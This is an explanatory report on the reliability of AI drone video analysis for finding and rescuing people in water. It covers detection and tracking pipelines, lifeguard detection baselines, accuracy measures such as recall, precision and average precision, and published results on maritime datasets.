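# Reliability of AI drone video analysis in water and coastal rescue

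## What drone video analysis does in a water rescue

Drone video analysis uses software to find people in the water in live video from a small uncrewed aircraft, and to warn rescuers about anyone who may be drowning. Lifeguard services fly drones over beaches in summer, and rescue crews fly them over the sea, rivers and lakes when somebody is missing. In France, rescue services widely use drones to locate victims, with night vision and thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, according to the Civil Protection Knowledge Network's *Rescue Missions with Drones in France* (2026). Without software, somebody has to watch the video throughout the flight.

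Many rescue drones also carry an inflatable float to drop beside a swimmer, and news reports do not always distinguish this from video analysis. A float is useful once somebody knows who is in trouble and where. The software is meant to provide that information sooner, or in places where nobody is looking.

### From camera to rescue

Suppose a drone is hovering off a busy beach when a swimmer 100 metres out begins to struggle. The video has to go through several steps before the software can prompt a lifeguard to enter the water, and any of those steps can fail.

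The software can detect a swimmer only if the camera has them in view, and a patrolling drone has most of a long beach out of view most of the time. Detection also depends on how large the swimmer appears in the frame. A high-resolution frame is about 3,840 pixels wide, so if it spans 100 metres of sea, a head 20 centimetres across is about eight pixels wide. Many systems save computing time by shrinking each frame before analysing it, and in a frame 1,280 pixels wide the same head is less than three pixels wide.

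The video link then carries the pictures to a computer on shore. Radio bandwidth is limited, so the drone compresses the video, which blurs small objects. A weak signal also delays or drops frames. Some designs instead run the software on the drone and transmit only the results, but this adds weight and means using a less powerful computer.

Software called a detector then marks people in each video frame and gives each mark a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train it on images in which human annotators have drawn boxes around swimmers. Higher scores indicate stronger detections, but marks that score 0.8 are not necessarily right 80% of the time. A basic detector processes each frame independently, so it may mark a swimmer in one frame, miss them behind a wave in the next and mark them again in the third.

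Tracking between frames joins those separate marks into the path of one person. The tracking software predicts where each swimmer should appear next, allows for the drone's movement and matches the prediction to the nearest new mark. It can swap the identities of two swimmers who cross paths. It can also record a swimmer who resurfaces after several seconds as a new person and lose their earlier path, which is serious if that path was the sign of trouble.

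Distress recognition means judging whether a person already detected is in trouble. It relies mostly on the person's movement over time (whether they are making headway, have stopped or have gone under) and sometimes on posture. The Star's *Israeli firm hopes AI can curb drownings* (2022) describes a fixed-camera example, SightBit's software, in a test in the Israeli city of Ashdod. The software uses surveillance cameras to estimate whether a person in the water is an adult or a child, whether they are moving or limp, and how the current is running at that spot.

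If the result exceeds a set limit, the system alerts a human to check a person or place. A useful alert includes a picture and a position, which the software calculates from the drone's location, height and camera angle. Designers often require the signs to persist for several seconds before the system sends an alert. This prevents many false alerts caused by passing waves, but it also delays the response to a swimmer who may have little time.

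A person then checks what the software has flagged. Sobrino (2026), in *Inteligencia Artificial para evitar ahogamientos en la playa*, describes this step at three Catalan beaches, in Roses, Platja d'Aro and Badalona, where the cameras are again fixed rather than mounted on drones. When the software detects movement compatible with drowning, an alarm goes off in a command centre. A lifesaving professional there decides whether the emergency is real, and the centre then sends the beach rescue service, which only then swims out, launches a boat or sends a float.

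Losses compound at each step between the camera and the rescuers. Suppose the camera covers the right water in 80% of emergencies, the system detects and tracks the person in 90% of those, it recognizes distress in 80% of the remaining cases, and the human accepts 90% of the correct alerts. With these invented figures, rescuers would learn of about 52 in every 100 emergencies through the system. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 90% figure for the detector, even though it covers only one step.

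### Finding a person and picking one out

How much each link matters depends on the task, and there are two quite different ones.

In a search, a crew looks for a missing person, such as a kayaker who has not come home or somebody who fell from a boat, in water where nobody else is expected. Anyone the detector finds is worth an alert, so the system has little need to recognise distress. Detection is the hard part. The person may be visible only as a head among whitecaps for a second or two as the drone passes, and the crew may fly over kilometres of empty sea. Floating debris, buoys and birds cause the false alerts.

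At a bathing beach, drone video analysis depends almost entirely on tracking and distress recognition. The lifeguard can already see that people are in the water, so correctly marking all 200 of them doesn't help unless the software also shows which one is in trouble. The software must also treat a broken track as a warning, because the detector can't mark a swimmer who has sunk. However, tracks also break often when children dive for fun, swimmers pass behind each other or ordinary waves interrupt the view.

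Good performance at one task is therefore weak evidence of good performance at the other. A system that reliably finds a lone swimmer in open water may be unable to recognize distress. Another may recognize distress well near the shore, where the drone hovers and people are large in the picture, but miss a distant head during a fast sweep. Anyone buying or operating such a system should first ask which of the two tasks the supplier tested.

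### Why minutes matter

Drowning injures and kills by depriving the body of oxygen, and the brain is harmed first. Rescuers try to minimize submersion time, the time a person spends under water. Seguin, Blaquière and colleagues (2018), in *Unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to prevent drowning*, describe it as the most powerful predictor of a victim's prognosis in the research on drowning. Once the swimmer has gone under, every delay in the chain above adds to submersion time. The reason for putting a float on a drone is that it can prevent submersion altogether if it arrives before the swimmer goes under.

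In 28 tests at sea in the summer of 2017, with professional lifeguards acting as victims, Seguin and colleagues compared the time a standard rescue took to provide a flotation device with the time a drone took to drop an inflatable buoy. The drone took about half as long, averaging 81 seconds against 179 in moderate seas and 99 against 198 in rough seas. Its times also varied less in rough seas, by plus or minus 34 seconds around the average, against 130 for the standard rescue. The sea state made no difference to how long the drone took to locate the victim, identify them and release the buoy.

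These are good results for a small experiment, though the lifeguards playing victims were conscious and could take hold of a buoy, which a limp swimmer cannot do. The results are also more modest than the manufacturer's account of a similar service. The Associated Press article *Life saving drones used to rescue swimmers off French coast* describes three drones on the Atlantic beaches of Nouvelle-Aquitaine in the summer after their 2016 launch. It reports that the drone reaches the danger spot four minutes before a lifeguard, and an employee of the maker, HELPER, says the devices helped some 50 swimmers in difficulty in the first year. That four-minute gain is longer than the average standard rescue took in Seguin's tests, in moderate or rough seas. Both figures can be right if the distances differed, so a service should time rescues on its own beach before relying on either.

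Euronews (2022) reports that a drone dropped a life jacket next to a boy struggling off Sagunto, near Valencia, as waves broke over his head. He held on to it until lifeguards arrived. The mayor said it was the fifth rescue by the town's drone service that season.

None of this evidence concerns video analysis. Seguin and colleagues compared two ways of responding to an emergency, whereas a detector could save time earlier, between when the swimmer gets into trouble and when someone notices. Cutting that interval by a minute helps as much as cutting the flight by a minute, but even accurate software saves no time if a lifeguard has already seen the swimmer.

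### The basic measures

Testers measure a system's performance by counting its successes and two kinds of error, misses and false alerts. A miss occurs when someone is in trouble and no alert comes in time. Testers have to set the time limit before the test, because an alert that comes after someone has been under water for five minutes may be correct but useless. A false alert occurs when the system sends an alert but nobody is in trouble.

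Recall is the share of real cases the system finds, and precision is the share of its detections or alerts that are correct. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection or sends an alert. The table gives invented counts for a test in which 20 people each act out an emergency. The testers run the same video through the system at two thresholds, and the system sends at most one alert for each emergency.

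| Confidence threshold | Emergencies with an alert in time | Misses | False alerts | Recall (per incident) | Precision (of alerts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 of 20 = 80% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 of 20 = 60% | 12 of 24 = 50% |

Raising the threshold on the same software removed 52 false alerts and added four misses. A supplier could truthfully quote 80% recall from the first row and 50% precision from the second, but a lifeguard could not get both at once. Recall and precision are informative only when reported together, at the same threshold and on the same video.

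The unit of counting matters as much. The table counts incidents, but developers often count frames. A swimmer who is in view for 20 seconds of video at 25 frames a second appears in 500 frames. If the detector marks the swimmer in 300 of them, recall per frame is only 60%, even though the system has had ample opportunity to find the person. Recall per frame would be higher, at 90%, if ten swimmers were each filmed for that long and the detector marked nine of them in every frame but missed the tenth entirely.

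### Drones on the beaches in 2026

Few of the drone services in the news in 2026 published anything these measures could apply to, in several cases because their drones were used for simpler tasks. In Florida, police in Sunny Isles Beach tested a drone that drops a flotation tube to swimmers in distress, according to WPLG's *Sunny Isles Beach police test drone that delivers flotation device in emergencies* (2026). Torrox, on the coast of southern Spain, planned to use two drones during the season, especially on busy weekends. One would drop floats while the other watched the beach and made public announcements (Woodward, 2026, *Torrox deploys lifeguard drones for patrols this summer*). The label "AI" can mislead here. Middle East AI News' *Dubai deploys AI robots and drones to keep beaches safe* (undated) applies it to drones, but the water rescue drone it describes functions as a flying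 lifebuoy. The robot alongside it is a motorised float that can tow up to 500 kilograms.

Bryant (2026) reports in *Fuengirola drones carry out nine beach rescues* that four drones in Fuengirola, also in southern Spain, completed 2,653 operations and 384 hours of flight in the first two months of summer. About 85% of the activity was routine surveillance and monitoring. The drones carried out nine rescues, or roughly one for every 43 hours of flight. These totals don't show whether software contributed to any of the rescues.

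*مسيّرات ذكية تنقذ الغرقى* (2026), an AFP article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that the French authorities are testing drones at Valras-Plage, a Mediterranean resort near Béziers. The drones use AI video analysis to spot people at risk of drowning and drop floats to them when necessary. The operator, Instadrone, specialises in drones for industrial sites and wants to expand into monitoring bathing areas. A drone a short way off the beach plays a recorded message telling swimmers that it will drop them a buoy if they are in danger. The message could also serve as a rough check on the software, since it gives swimmers who are fine a chance to signal that.

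The trial took place in a summer when drownings in France rose. *Drowning Surveillance During the Summer of 2026* (2026), from the national public health agency, Santé publique France, reports 925 drownings, including non-fatal ones, between 1 May and 15 July, 14% more than a year earlier. Deaths rose from 241 to 274, an increase the agency does not consider statistically significant. By 23 August, the sports minister had cited 301 deaths since 19 June and lamented that many happened where bathing was neither authorised nor supervised, according to Xinhua's *France : 301 décès par noyade enregistrés depuis le 19 juin* (2026).

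A drone at a resort can reach only some of these people. Of the 274 deaths, 102 occurred in regions with no coastline and 60 in swimming pools and other artificial bathing places, with some deaths counted in both groups. Automatic detection would arguably add most on the unsupervised stretches that worry the minister, because no lifeguard is there to notice first. But a rescuer is also least likely to be near enough to act on an alert there, so the drone would probably need to carry its own float.

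*Plus efficaces que l'œil humain* (2026), a report of 22 August by the French radio station RTL, takes its title from a claim that the drones in the Valras-Plage system are more effective than the human eye. The title is in quotation marks but names no speaker, so it is unclear whether the operator, an official or a lifeguard made the comparison. The claim comes with no number, and the AFP article in Al Bayan gives no detection figures either, such as recall, the number of false alerts or the hours of testing.

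According to the headline on Sobrino's report about the Catalan cameras, the system multiplies the capacity of the human eye by 25 "in analysis and detection". This can't refer to recall, the share of cases found, unless lifeguards find 4% of cases or fewer, because recall can't exceed 100%. The figure may refer to the area under watch or the number of swimmers the software follows at once. Either could be a real advantage without leading to more rescues. To support a claim about the human eye, a tester would have to give lifeguards and software the same water with the same people in trouble, and count the misses and false alerts of both.

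## Measure how well people detect casualties without AI

Before a service can tell whether software helps, it needs to know how many casualties its own people find, how quickly they find them, and how often they respond to somebody who is fine. Researchers have studied this mostly with pool lifeguards, less often with beach lifeguards, and hardly at all with people watching drone video. In these studies, experienced lifeguards detected from about 15% to 95% of drownings, depending largely on the task.

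### Why rare events are hard to watch for

Lifeguards spend almost all their time looking at people who are in no danger, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims* (Laxton and Crundall, 2017) cites a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials, but only 7% when they appeared in half. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they respond.

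A lifeguard may work for weeks without seeing a drowning. Wolfe's experiment suggests that tests with frequent drownings overestimate how well people would detect them on an ordinary day, although it doesn't provide a miss rate for beaches.

Drowning can also look like play. A struggling swimmer splashes and bobs, as children do for fun, and an unconscious one may look like somebody floating face down on purpose. Lifeguards' attention lapses too. *Lifeguards* (Schwebel, Jones and colleagues, 2010) cites an observational study in which lifeguards were attending to their assigned area 91% of the time. That is good for such a dull task, but the other 9% comes to more than five minutes in every hour.

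Detection probably also gets worse during a watch. In *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, Sharpe and Smith (2024) asked 108 working lifeguards to watch an animated pool with 32 bathers for an hour. Every five minutes, one bather sank over 30 seconds without a struggle. Lifeguards with more than 100 months' experience detected drownings at a steady rate until about 35 minutes in, when their rate dropped significantly. For those with roughly one to eight years' experience, the rate had already fallen by the second drowning, and novices detected none from the sixth onwards. However, every lifeguard saw the same drownings in the same order, so some of the later ones may have been harder to see.

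A study using pool videos found weaker evidence that detection declines over time. In *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards*, Smith, Obine and colleagues (2025) showed 25 lifeguards two half-hour videos of about 35 people. They told the lifeguards to scan the whole pool every ten seconds during one video, as some training agencies recommend, and to scan however felt natural during the other. Detection fell by nine percentage points between the middle and final thirds of the hazards under the ten-second rule, but did not decline significantly under natural scanning.

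No lifeguard managed to follow the rule. Even when trying, they looked at all three parts of the pool in only 42% of the ten-second periods. They detected 53% of hazards with the rule and 50% without it. Most of the hazards were less serious, such as unsafe diving, and each video contained only two acted drownings, so these figures are not drowning detection rates. But a supplier who assumes that a lifeguard checks every swimmer every ten seconds is comparing the software with a standard that no lifeguard in the study met.

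### Manikins on the pool floor

In the best-known study, the lifeguard training firm Jeff Ellis and Associates and Poseidon Technologies tested on-duty lifeguards without warning. They ran more than 500 tests with submerged manikins in a variety of pools in 2001, according to *Aquatic DROP Drills*, a guide to unannounced drills from the insurer Redwoods Group. Brener and Oostman published the results in 2002.

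The industry standard is for a lifeguard to notice a casualty within 10 seconds and reach them within another 20. Laxton and Crundall report that in tests, more than 90% of lifeguards failed to notice a manikin within 10 seconds, and only 43% had noticed it within 30. In 14% of the tests, nobody noticed it within three minutes. The lifeguards who found it took an average of 1 minute 14 seconds.

The average detection time over successful searches leaves out the manikins that lifeguards never find. Suppose lifeguards find nine manikins in 30 seconds each and a tenth in 150 seconds, for an average of 42 seconds. If they never find the tenth, the average drops to 30 seconds, even though they did worse. The share found within a fixed time is a safer measure because it counts every manikin not found in time as a failure.

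These results should not be treated as the general human baseline. Poseidon sold camera systems that detect drowning in pools, so it stood to gain from a poor result. The manikins also gave no warning at the surface, whereas a real swimmer often struggles first. Some may have been nearly invisible. *From the Bottom Up*, a trade article in Aquatics International, reports that when child manikins were filmed from lifeguard chairs, slight movement of the water's surface could hide them. Neither more vigilance nor software attached to a camera in the same chair would solve that problem.

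### Lifeguards watching video

Video lets researchers show many people the same drowning and count false alarms as well as misses. Laxton and Crundall filmed volunteers from lifesaving clubs in a pool and showed the clips to 30 lifeguards and 30 people with no lifeguarding experience. Each clip lasted about 30 seconds and contained three, six or nine swimmers. In 30 of the 45 clips, one swimmer acted out a drowning by struggling or going limp, and viewers pressed a key when they saw it.

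Lifeguards detected 94.8% of the drownings and non-lifeguards 81.6%. These percentages exclude six clips that drew many premature responses, including one in which a swimmer had merely taken a very long stroke under water. Lifeguards also responded faster, in 3.6 seconds compared with 4.5. Together, the two groups missed limp swimmers slightly more often than struggling ones.

This is close to the best that people can do, because there were few swimmers, the clips were short and two-thirds of them contained a drowning. Lifeguards also responded to about 20% of the clips in which nobody drowned. At that rate, an hour of 30-second clips would produce about 24 false alarms, and lifeguards on a beach don't swim out that often. On duty they presumably wait for stronger evidence, so they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more drownings.

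A 2011 beach experiment by Page and colleagues is close to the opposite extreme. They showed 69 beach lifeguards a 12-minute animation of 63 swimmers, one of whom vanished after ten minutes. Only 16% noticed. The figure was 29% when the lifeguards had been told of a rip current, a strong flow out to sea, on one side of the scene, but the difference was not statistically significant. Laxton and Crundall point out that the swimmer went under within five seconds and showed no sign of distress, which they think may be unrealistic.

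The eye-tracking results are more useful than the percentages. Without the warning about the current, 12 lifeguards looked at the right part of the screen in the last 3.5 seconds before the swimmer disappeared, but five of them missed the disappearance. A service therefore can't assume that a lifeguard facing a swimmer has checked that swimmer.

The largest differences come from an experiment that varied the crowd and the speed of drowning separately. In *An expert-novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance* (Sharpe, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each watched an animated pool in nine one-hour sessions, with 11 drownings an hour. The table gives recall per incident for the ten experienced lifeguards, defined as those with more than three months in the job.

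| Bathers in view | Swimmer sinks over 10 seconds | Over 30 seconds | Over 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74% | 77% | 87% |
| 32 | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| 48 | 15% | 23% | 35% |

The size of the crowd mattered more than the time available. With 48 bathers in view and 90 seconds to notice, experienced lifeguards detected 35% of drownings, less than half their rate with 16 bathers and 10 seconds. Novice lifeguards' detection rate fell from 75% in the easiest condition to 1% in the hardest. False alarms also rose with the crowd, so the lifeguards had become worse at telling drowning bathers from safe ones, rather than more cautious about raising the alarm.

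These animated bathers never splashed, shouted or had friends who waved for help, and each lifeguard watched alone, so real lifeguards on a busy beach should do better than 15%. However, animation alone doesn't explain the poor results, because viewers in another study did no better with film. *Beyond certification* (Sharpe, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared a half-hour animation with a film of a real pool, each with 16 bathers and six drownings. The 16 experienced lifeguards and 16 people with no experience detected an average of 3.9 drownings in the animation and 3.5 in the film. Across both versions, the lifeguards averaged 4.7 out of six and the others 2.7.

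Experience clearly helps in pools. *Search for a distressed swimmer in a dynamic, real-world environment* (Laxton, Guest and colleagues, 2021) used footage of real swimmers in distress in a busy pool, and lifeguards again found them more often and faster than other people. The evidence from beaches is less consistent. In Page's study, more experienced lifeguards did better, but judging by his percentages, the less experienced group had only about a dozen people. *Detection performance*, a WIRH research summary, reports that when 43 UK beach lifeguards were later tested with two 20-minute beach films, the less experienced ones detected as many hazards as the others.

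Training can also improve lifeguards' unaided detection. In a second experiment, Sharpe and colleagues gave 16 less experienced lifeguards four weekly half-hour sessions in which they watched animated drownings and then saw the ones they had missed. Their detection on the filmed pool improved significantly, while another group that did general memory exercises showed no measurable improvement. Such training is a cheap alternative to buying software, but it can also distort a before-and-after comparison. If a service trains its lifeguards after measuring their baseline and before installing the software, it may credit the software with the effect of the training.

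### Searching from the air

A drone looks down on the water, while a lifeguard on a tower sees it at a shallow angle, so some of the benefit of a drone system may come from the viewpoint rather than the software. Claesson and colleagues (2017) tested this at Tylösand beach in Sweden, in *Drones may be used to save lives*. They submerged a manikin in a 100-by-100-metre area of water and timed how long it took to reach it in ten searches by a party of 14 surf lifeguards and ten using a drone that sent live video to a tablet.

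The median time to contact was 47 seconds with the drone and 4 minutes 34 seconds with the lifeguard search party. The drone's times also varied less. The middle half fell between 38 and 58 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 56 seconds to 7 minutes 48 seconds for the lifeguards.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the conditions favoured the drone. The water was less than two metres deep, so an overhead camera had a good chance of seeing the bottom. The searchers knew which square to search and that there was something in it, and a drone can view a square that size quickly, while people in the water have to cover it piece by piece. The drone would lose much of that advantage in deep or cloudy water, or if a caller could say only that a child was missing somewhere along a kilometre of beach. The experiment also began after somebody had raised the alarm, so it didn't test whether anyone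 would notice a swimmer going under.

For a buyer of AI, the most important detail is that a person was watching the tablet. If a supplier compares a drone with AI software against lifeguards on the beach, the result combines the benefits of both the drone and the software. Claesson's result suggests that the drone alone could account for much of the improvement.

Searching from the air doesn't always work this well. In *Experimental Evaluation of Shark Detection Rates by Aerial Observers* (2014), Robbins, Peddemors and colleagues anchored 2.5-metre plywood sharks about two metres below the surface of Jervis Bay, Australia. Observers flew past in a light plane and a helicopter at about 150 metres. They knew the models were there, wore polarised sunglasses and had fairly clear, sheltered water. Even so, the overall sighting rate was 12.5% from the plane and 17.1% from the helicopter, and 15%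 of reported sightings didn't match any model.

Distance explains much of this. From the helicopter, observers saw about half of the models at 100 metres from the flight path, but beyond 300 metres neither crew saw more than 9%. Sun glare also lowered the rate. These figures don't apply directly to drowning, because a swimmer at the surface is easier to see than a submerged shark, and a drone can fly lower and hover. They are a better guide to a fast search for somebody who has already gone under, where one pass could miss a person on either side of the flight path.

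People can also see something in the video without knowing what it is. For their student thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Tolkningsbarhet av videoflöde från drönare i sjöräddningssyfte* (2025), Thompson and Wallerman asked 24 volunteer sea rescuers to interpret clips of a yellow dummy floating near the shore. The drone was a fixed-wing model that the Swedish Sea Rescue Society is developing for long range and high speed, with some loss of picture quality.

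In the first three clips, 97% of the answers showed that the rescuer had noticed the dummy. But some rescuers described it only as a floating object, and others mistook it for something else, such as a canoe. In one clip, six rescuers pointed out a shoal near the dummy, while three described the water as clear or safe. A boat crew relying on those three could have run aground. Of the 24 rescuers, 17 thought the video was good enough for a rescue, though all of them found footage from an ordinary commercial quadcopter easier to interpret.

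Thompson and Wallerman had already pointed the camera at the dummy, and the drone circled it, so the near-perfect noticing rate is weak evidence of how often a rescuer would find someone during a search. The rescuers' mistakes are more informative, because they made them in good weather with the target in view. One participant also worried that small screens and poor light would make the video very hard to read on board, and that another screen would distract the crew from the water.

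### How a service can measure its own baseline

None of these experiments measures how well people do the job that beach software is supposed to take over, which is watching live drone video of a crowded sea for hours in case somebody gets into trouble. A service that wants a figure for this will have to measure it itself.

Vignac, Lebihain and colleagues (2022) give a small-scale example of how to measure detection without AI in *Ability of Lifeguards to Detect Submerged Manikins in Public Swimming Pool Environments*. They ran 108 tests with four lifeguards in two French pools, varying the distance to the manikin, its depth, the lifeguard's station and the number of people in the pool. They concluded that quick detection depended on the fit between the lifeguard and the surroundings rather than on the lifeguard's ability alone. They recommend repeating the tests at other pools to find problem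 spots.

A beach service can run similar tests with trained swimmers who act out distress and a manikin for casualties under water. The service first sets a time limit for detection. A supervisor then starts each drill at a random time without telling the lifeguards being tested, while extra staff watch the real bathers. Some pools announce a drill just before it begins, but that tests only the response, because the lifeguards already know something is about to happen.

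For every drill, somebody should write down:

- when the distress began, when anyone first noticed it and when a rescuer arrived
- who noticed, from where, and how long they had been on watch
- the number of bathers, the sea state, the glare and the casualty's distance from shore
- the drone's height and the screen in use, if someone was watching video

The service should include every miss in the results and also log false alarms during ordinary hours, such as when a lifeguard goes out to a swimmer who turns out to be fine. Without a count of false alarms, a team that responds to everything will appear to be the best.

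The drills are worth running in two ways, once with the normal beach watch and once with a person also watching the drone video. The difference in results is what the drone contributes. The service can repeat the drills later with the software running, when lifeguards may watch differently because they expect alerts.

A small number of drills gives only a rough estimate. If lifeguards detect 14 casualties out of 20, their recall per incident is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. With 56 out of 80, the range narrows to between 59% and 79%. Most services would need a full season, or combined results from several beaches, to reach 80 drills. Even then, the result will probably slightly overestimate how well lifeguards normally detect casualties, because regular drills make casualties less rare and keep people alert.

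A service can use such a baseline to interpret claims like RTL's headline that drones are more effective than the human eye. A system that detects 60% of drownings would find a larger share than the experienced lifeguards in Sharpe and colleagues' one-hour watches did when they had 32 or more bathers in view, but a smaller share than they did with 16. The claim is therefore testable only if the supplier names the people, the task and the conditions. For example, the supplier could claim that the software found more acted drownings within 30 seconds than an experienced lifeguard watching the same drone video, with 50 bathers in moderate waves, and raised no more false alarms.

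## Read the published accuracy figures for finding people in water

Researchers have tested detection software far more often than they have tested people watching drone video, but nearly all of their figures measure how well the software marks people in single frames. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the usual score for detecting people ranged from about 32% to 79%. These scores don't measure the chance of finding a casualty, and both the software and the footage differed between tests.

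Some suppliers quote an "accuracy" figure, which can mean the share of frames the software classified correctly. If 95 of every 100 test frames show empty water, software that never marks anyone is 95% accurate by this measure.

### When a box counts as correct

A human annotator draws a box around each person in a test image, and the detector draws its own boxes. To decide whether two boxes match, testers divide the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5.

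If a swimmer fills a box 10 pixels square and the detector draws a box of the same size three pixels too far right and three too low, the boxes share 7 × 7 = 49 pixels. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 49 = 151 pixels, so the IoU is 49/151, or 0.32. The tester records two errors, a false detection and an undetected swimmer. For a boat 100 pixels square, the same offset gives an IoU of 0.89, and the tester counts the detection as correct.

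A strict overlap rule can make a detector look worse than it is, especially with small targets. If a 3,840-pixel-wide frame spans 100 metres of sea, a box that is three pixels off is misplaced by about eight centimetres, and a rescuer sent to that spot would still find the swimmer. Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues (2022) argue in *MOBDrone* that detecting the person matters more in a rescue than placing the box exactly. They prefer the score at an IoU of 0.5 for this reason and because hand-drawn boxes are imprecise at the edges.

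Many papers also give a stricter score, averaged over ten IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95. The two scores can differ widely for the same detections, so a buyer can compare products by score only if both suppliers used the same rule.

### What average precision measures

The score is usually average precision, which combines recall and precision over all confidence thresholds. For example, if a detector makes six detections in a set of test images containing five people, the tester ranks the detections by confidence score and works down the list.

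| Confidence score | Correct? | Recall (per frame) so far | Precision (of detections) so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1 of 5 = 20% | 1 of 1 = 100% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2 of 5 = 40% | 2 of 2 = 100% |
| 0.80 | No | 2 of 5 = 40% | 2 of 3 = 67% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 3 of 5 = 60% | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| 0.50 | No | 3 of 5 = 60% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| 0.40 | Yes | 4 of 5 = 80% | 4 of 6 = 67% |

Each time the detector finds another person, the tester notes the precision at that point. The fifth person, whom the detector never finds, counts as zero. Average precision is therefore (100 + 100 + 75 + 67 + 0) ÷ 5, or about 68%. Scoring programs first smooth the figures slightly, which makes little difference here.

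Average precision summarises the detector's results across all thresholds, but a service has to run the software at one, and no threshold in the table gives a 68% chance of finding somebody. At a threshold of 0.85, the detector finds two people out of five and marks nothing wrongly. At 0.4, it finds four, but a third of its marks are wrong.

Very different detectors can also have the same average precision. One might find 68 of 100 swimmers with no false detections but miss the other 32 at every threshold. Another might find all 100, but with about a third of its detections false at every threshold, which would leave someone a lot of checking to do. Both would have an average precision of 68%.

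The score also doesn't cover people the annotator couldn't see. A swimmer who has sunk out of sight has no box, so missing them doesn't lower the detector's score.

Most headline figures are averages over several kinds of object, which researchers call mean average precision. *Comparative Study of YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12 Lightweight Models* (Satore, Jao and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.8% for its best detector at an IoU of 0.5. That detector scored about 96% on buoys, 96% on jet skis and 93% on boats, but 79% on swimmers. A search crew would mostly care about the swimmer score, which is about ten points lower than the average a supplier could truthfully advertise.

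### Who is in the test footage

Satore and colleagues used SeaDronesSee, one of two public datasets that researchers often use for this problem. The other is MOBDrone.

Varga, Kiefer and colleagues (2021), in *SeaDronesSee*, took more than 20 volunteers out by boat on several days and filmed them swimming in open water, some in life jackets. The drones flew 5 to 260 metres above them. The dataset has more than 54,000 frames and 400,000 labelled objects, but most of the frames are consecutive video for testing trackers. The original detection test had only 5,630 images. A second version has about 14,000 images and a different list of objects. The organisers keep the test images' labels secret and score researchers' results on their own server.

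MOBDrone is a dataset of drone video that simulates people who have fallen overboard. Cafarelli and colleagues filmed two professional divers, a man and a woman, off a closed beach near Pisa. The divers swam, waved for help or floated as if unconscious, sometimes partly under water. The dataset has 66 clips and 126,170 frames, filmed from heights of 10 to 60 metres, with about 113,000 boxes around people. More than a quarter of the frames contain no labelled object, which makes them useful for counting false detections.

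Both datasets are better for testing searches for a missing person than for testing surveillance of a bathing beach. Neither shows a crowd of bathers or a real emergency, and the same two adults play every swimmer in MOBDrone's staged scenes. A good score on either dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a system detects children in shallow water.

The first scores are now out of date. In 2021, Varga and colleagues' best detector averaged 54.7% at an IoU of 0.5. It scored 78.1% for swimmers without life jackets and 82.4% for those wearing them, but low scores for empty life jackets (0.6%) and people sitting in boats pulled the average down.

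Cafarelli and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on everyday photographs but not on the team's sea footage. The best scored 37.8% for people. It drew a box in the right place for 82% of them, but labelled only 29% as people. It labelled another 27% as birds and 19% as aeroplanes. These scores are a reason to be wary of off-the-shelf software that hasn't been trained on sea footage, but they are not a sound basis for judging current rescue systems.

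### The best scores from 2025 and 2026

The benchmarking project DetectionBench has since trained ten newer detectors on the second version of SeaDronesSee. Its *RF-DETR Medium Finetuned on SeaDronesSee*, published in 2026, lists their results. The table compares the best result with the scores from 2021 and 2025, all at an IoU of 0.5.

| Source | Best average over all objects | Same detector, swimmers only |
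|---|---|---|
| Varga and colleagues, 2021 | 54.7% | 78.1% without life jackets, 82.4% with |
| Satore and colleagues, 2025 | 88.8% | 79% |
| DetectionBench, 2026 | 83.5% | 76.1% |

The average rose by about 30 points in five years, but the score for swimmers didn't rise. The increase in the average therefore comes from the other objects, and the second version changed the list of those. The swimmer scores don't prove that detectors have stopped improving, because the images changed and the later tests put swimmers with and without life jackets in one group.

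Small differences between detectors' scores are weak evidence that one is better. RF-DETR Medium leads DetectionBench at an IoU of 0.5, but YOLOv26m leads on the stricter average. RF-DETR's score for swimmers falls from 76% to 30% on that stricter measure. YOLOv8m scored 11 points lower than the smaller YOLOv8s, which suggests that luck in training can matter as much as the choice of model.

There are other reasons to expect lower accuracy at sea. DetectionBench scored its detectors on validation images because the test labels are secret. It also stopped training automatically when progress stalled, which developers normally judge using the validation images, so its scores may be slightly too high. Satore and colleagues cut each picture into tiles and kept at most one tile of empty water per picture. If they filtered their test tiles the same way, their 90% precision would be lower on a real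 search, where nearly every frame is empty.

High scores can also depend on slow processing. In *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, Ahmed and Pizarro (2025) ran one detector on SeaDronesSee images. When they shrank each image to 640 pixels across, the detector averaged 35% over all objects and processed seven frames a second. When they cut the full-size images into overlapping tiles, it averaged 62% but processed only 0.6 frames a second. At that rate, a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel about 17 metres between processed frames. Their own method, which uses fewer tiles when the drone flies low, reached 52% at just under two frames a second.

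The Maritime Computer Vision workshop (MaCVi), which grew out of SeaDronesSee, runs public competitions and is the natural place to look for the best results. Its last competition on drone video was for tracking, in the 2024 edition. The competitions described in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) were for cameras on boats and under water. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports five competitions that ran until March 2026, none of them about finding people from drones. The fifth edition, which held its competitions in September and October 2026, had none either. If a supplier cites a recent MaCVi result, it is therefore evidence about another task.

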